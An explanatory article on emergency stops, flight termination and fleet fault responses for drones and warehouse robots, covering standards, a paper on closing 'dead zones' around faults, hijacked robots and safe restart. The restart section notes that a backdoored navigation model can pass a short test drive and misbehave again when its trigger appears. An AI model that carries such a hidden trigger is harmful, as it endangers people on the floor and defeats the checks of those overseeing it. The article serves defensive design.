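Cutting the motors stops a drone from flying away, but from 30 metres it hits the ground after about 2.5 seconds, at roughly 24 metres a second. PX4 leaves automatic flight termination off by default because of this danger. A parachute reduces the impact but takes time to open. If it needs 1.5 seconds, the drone falls about 11 metres first, so a parachute does little at rooftop height. PX4 can block takeoff if the parachute system is missing or faulty.

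The trigger for an emergency response should not depend on the software that may have failed. According to the manual for PX4, an open-source autopilot, the drone parachute standard ASTM F3322-18 requires an external automatic trigger. PX4 can receive a signal from such a device, but if the autopilot then has to release the parachute, an intruder who controls the autopilot could block the release. In the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a second small processor that ends the flight if it loses contact with the main one. This protects against a software crash, but not against an intruder who keeps the main processor running and communicating normally.

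Such automatic choices matter most when the pilot cannot see the drone or the ground below it. The main US rule for these flights, known as Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. Government auditors found gaps in the planning for collision avoidance. Operators would also need training, safety and cybersecurity programmes, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

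### The emergency stop

Machines on the ground usually have an emergency stop button that follows ISO 13850, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must trigger the stop, which must work at all times and override every other function. No start command may take effect until a person deliberately resets the device, and the reset itself must not set the machine moving. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

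A person who sees danger should be able to press the stop button without first considering the consequences. Designers therefore have to work out in advance what the stop will do to a raised load or a trapped person. Under the standard, the stop must not prevent the release of trapped people, and brakes or magnetic grips may have to keep working.

A category 0 stop cuts the motors' power immediately, while a category 1 stop slows the machine under control and then cuts the power. The controlled stop is gentler on an arm with a heavy load, but if a compromised computer controls the slowing, an intruder could keep the arm moving. A separate safety controller can prevent this by cutting the power after a fixed time, whether or not the arm has slowed.

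The emergency stop button also needs to be independent of the navigation program. If pressing it only sends that program a message, the robot stops only if the program acts on the message. A button wired to the safety controller, which also receives the scanner's signal, works even if an intruder has root access to the navigation computer. A stop sent over a network is vulnerable too. Flaws in the Vision 60 robot could let an intruder send its emergency stop command or cut off the real operator.

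ISO and the EU regulation both specify that an emergency stop is only a backup. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and if that takes two seconds, a cart moving at 2 metres a second will have travelled 4 metres.

### When the attacker triggers the stop

Some safety rules let an attacker halt a site remotely without breaking into its systems. The EU regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if a validation signal does not arrive within a set time. Autonomous vehicles with a remote supervision function must not run while that function is inactive. An attacker who jams the radio could therefore stop every such machine in a warehouse that follows the law. Letting the machines continue would be worse, because the same jamming would then block a genuine stop command.

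A shorter time limit makes a cart react sooner but causes more needless stops. Suppose a cart expects ten signals a second and 1% of them get lost at random. If it stops after three missing signals in a row, it will stop needlessly about once every 28 hours, and a fleet of 100 carts will have a needless stop about every 17 minutes. If each cart waits for five, the fleet will have one roughly every four months, but a cart moving at 2 metres a second will travel 1 metre before reacting instead of 0.6 metres. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so needless stops would be more frequent than this.

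A false stop command can be dangerous on a drone. PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, an older page of the manual, explains that a ground station or a second onboard computer can order a drone to end its flight. A forged order could drop the drone on people below, so termination commands need at least as much protection as commands to fly. On a cart, a forged stop mainly causes delay, but a blocked stop can kill someone, so a cart should stop readily and require much stronger proof before it starts again.

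Operators can also limit how much one stop affects. ISO 13850 allows separate buttons for separate parts of a site if stopping everything would add hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Anyone standing at a button has to be able to tell which area it stops. Remote stops can use the same areas, with the system authenticating and recording whoever sends them, while anyone can still use the physical buttons. Operators also need to investigate repeated false stops, because staff who tire of them may be tempted to disable the stop function.

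### Closing a small area instead of stopping the fleet

A fleet of hundreds of robots loses a lot of work if every local problem stops them all. Sudden stops can also cause further collisions, according to earlier research cited in *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, an October 2026 paper on automated guided vehicles (AGVs). The paper proposes a fail-operational response called a dead zone, a small rectangle around a fault that the fleet controller closes off while the other robots keep working.

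The paper uses the usual grid of cells and time steps. When the controller announces a zone, robots already inside must stay there, since they may be faulty themselves. Robots whose routes avoid the zone carry on. For the rest, the paper compares two strategies:

- **Basic handling:** A robot follows its planned route into the zone and stops as soon as it is inside. It does not wait at the edge, where it could block other traffic.
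- **Escaping:** A robot that is far enough away drives to the ring of cells around the zone, follows the ring counterclockwise without waiting, and then rejoins its route. If it is too close, or if the detour would change its timing too much, it uses basic handling.

Basic handling is safe because no robot outside the zone departs from its original collision-free plan. Escaping needs a proof, since a detour changes when a robot reaches each later cell. Let P be the number of cells in the ring. For a zone w cells wide and h cells high,

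P = 2(w + h) + 4

The proof first shows that no escaping robot is ever more than P cells from where its original plan would have put it. Two such robots can therefore come at most 2P cells closer together than planned. If all robots start with routes that keep them at least

d = 2P + 1

cells apart at all times, two robots can never end up in the same cell. A similar argument about timing rules out two robots swapping cells. No escaping robot arrives more than P steps late. For a zone of one cell, P is 8 and the robots must stay 17 cells apart. For a zone of 3 by 3 cells, the required distance is 33.

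The proof also assumes that the original routes are free of collisions, that there is only one zone at a time, no larger than a size fixed in advance, and that robots don't change their plans while escaping. The whole ring must be open floor, which is a serious restriction in a warehouse where racks leave only narrow aisles. The paper leaves narrow corridors to future work.

### What the simulations found

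The researchers tested the strategies on a simulated grid of 50 by 50 cells. They did 30 runs of 1,000 steps for each combination of fleet size, zone size and strategy. The zone appeared between a sixth and a third of the way through each run. They also tested escaping with less distance between robots than the proof requires. The table shows approximate averages for 15 robots. Where there are two figures for finished jobs, the first is for the smallest zone and the second for the largest.

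| Response | Required distance between robots | Jobs finished | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | None beyond normal | 50 | 175 |
| Basic handling | None beyond normal | 210 | 10–16 |
| Escaping, as proved | 2P + 1 | 74 to 38 | Almost none |
| Escaping, reduced distance | P + 1 | 120 to 75 | Almost none |
| Escaping, smallest distance | P/2 | 160 to 125 | Almost none |

Basic handling usually trapped one or two robots in the zone, while the escape strategy trapped at most the one already there. The proven distance prevented all collisions. With the smallest distance, 1 of the 30 runs with 25 robots (3%) had a collision. There were no collisions with the reduced distance of P + 1, but 30 runs without a collision could easily happen by chance even if the true rate were several per cent.

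The comparison makes a full stop look worse than it would usually be, because the simulated fleet never restarted. Keeping the proven distance, however, slows the fleet all the time. An undisturbed fleet of 15 would finish about 225 jobs, the sum of the finished and lost jobs under a full stop. With the distance needed for even the smallest zone, only about five robots could drive at once, and the fleet finished 74 jobs. A fleet that didn't keep this distance would have to stand still for about two-thirds of the run to lose as much work. A site that can restart after an hour would therefore get more done with basic handling or an occasional full stop.

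### If the faulty robot is hostile

The dead-zone method would not contain a hijacked robot that can still move. The method tells robots inside the zone to stay there, but an intruder can make a robot ignore that instruction. A robot moving at 2 metres a second could drive out from the middle of a 10-metre-wide zone in 2.5 seconds. Basic handling would add to the danger by sending other robots into the zone.

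The controller also needs the robot's true position. If the hijacked robot reports a false one, the controller may close the wrong area. After ten seconds at 2 metres a second, the robot could be anywhere within 20 metres of its last confirmed position, a circle of more than 1,250 square metres. The paper covers only zones smaller than 1% of the floor, which is 100 square metres in a warehouse of 100 by 100 metres.

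An attacker could also use a false report to close a second zone while robots are still escaping from the first, a case the proof does not cover. The proof also treats communication delay as negligible, so a robot one cell away has time to turn. If the announcement takes half a second to arrive, a cart moving at 2 metres a second travels another metre in that time. According to the paper, a real site would need a larger safety distance to allow for this delay.

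Dead zones therefore suit a fallen box or a robot with a broken wheel. If a robot may be hijacked, staff should stop every vehicle in the area and stay out until a ceiling camera or another independent source confirms where the robot is and someone has cut its drive power. The stop has to act through each vehicle's own safety controller, because a hijacked robot can ignore a stop message from the fleet controller. The Verify-Adapt-Hold method, which checks reports before the fleet reacts, works for a suspected obstacle, but people should not have to share the floor with a possibly hijacked robot during the check.

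### When a person takes over

A person can take over only if the manual controls bypass whatever the attacker has compromised. In the 2012 spoofing test in New Mexico, the safety pilot could save the helicopter because the false signal had not affected the radio controls. If a quadrotor loses its position estimate during assisted manual flight, PX4 stops holding its position but still holds its height. If the drone has no height estimate either, PX4 only keeps it level when the pilot releases the sticks. In both cases, the pilot has to judge position by eye, which is impossible if the drone is out of sight.

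The EU regulation lets the remote supervisor of an autonomous warehouse vehicle step in only when the supervisor can see the vehicle and its working area, directly or through cameras, and the vehicle's protective devices are working. An intruder who controls the cameras could make an occupied aisle look empty, so someone should check the floor in person after a suspected attack.

### Restarting safely

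Pressing a reset button shows only that a person has released the stop. Under the EU regulation, restarting normally takes a deliberate action, and the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone. If that isn't possible, the machine must prevent the start or warn people early enough for them to get away. The regulation allows automatic machines to restart on their own if this creates no danger. That exception is unsuitable after an attack, because the attacker may have changed the software that checks for danger.

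Switching a robot off and on again clears a temporary fault, but it reloads the same files from storage. A backdoored model will pass a short test drive and misbehave again when its trigger appears. What staff need to repair depends on where the attacker interfered:

| What the attacker changed | Restart without repair | Repair before restart |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor's signal | The robot works until the false signal returns | Find the source, or navigate with other sensors |
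| The model or the planner's instructions | The altered files load again | Reinstall from a trusted copy |
| Commands on their way to the motors | The intruder's program may start with the computer | Wipe the computer and close the route of entry |
| Messages from the fleet controller | Forged orders can resume | Replace keys and passwords, and delete waiting orders |

Reinstalling a model helps only if the original was sound. If the supplier delivered it with a backdoor, the trusted copy has it too, and the owner needs a different model or a robot that works without a model. The regulation requires a machine to show at any time which safety-related software is installed. After a break-in, staff should use a separate computer to confirm what is installed, and copy the logs before a reinstallation deletes them.

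The decision to restart needs both a security specialist, who can judge whether the intruder still has access, and the person responsible for machine safety, who can check the scanner, brakes and protective fields. A sensible first run uses one vehicle at low speed, with nobody on the floor and a test object in its path. If the vehicle stops correctly, staff know that its scanner and brakes work, but they still have to check the model.
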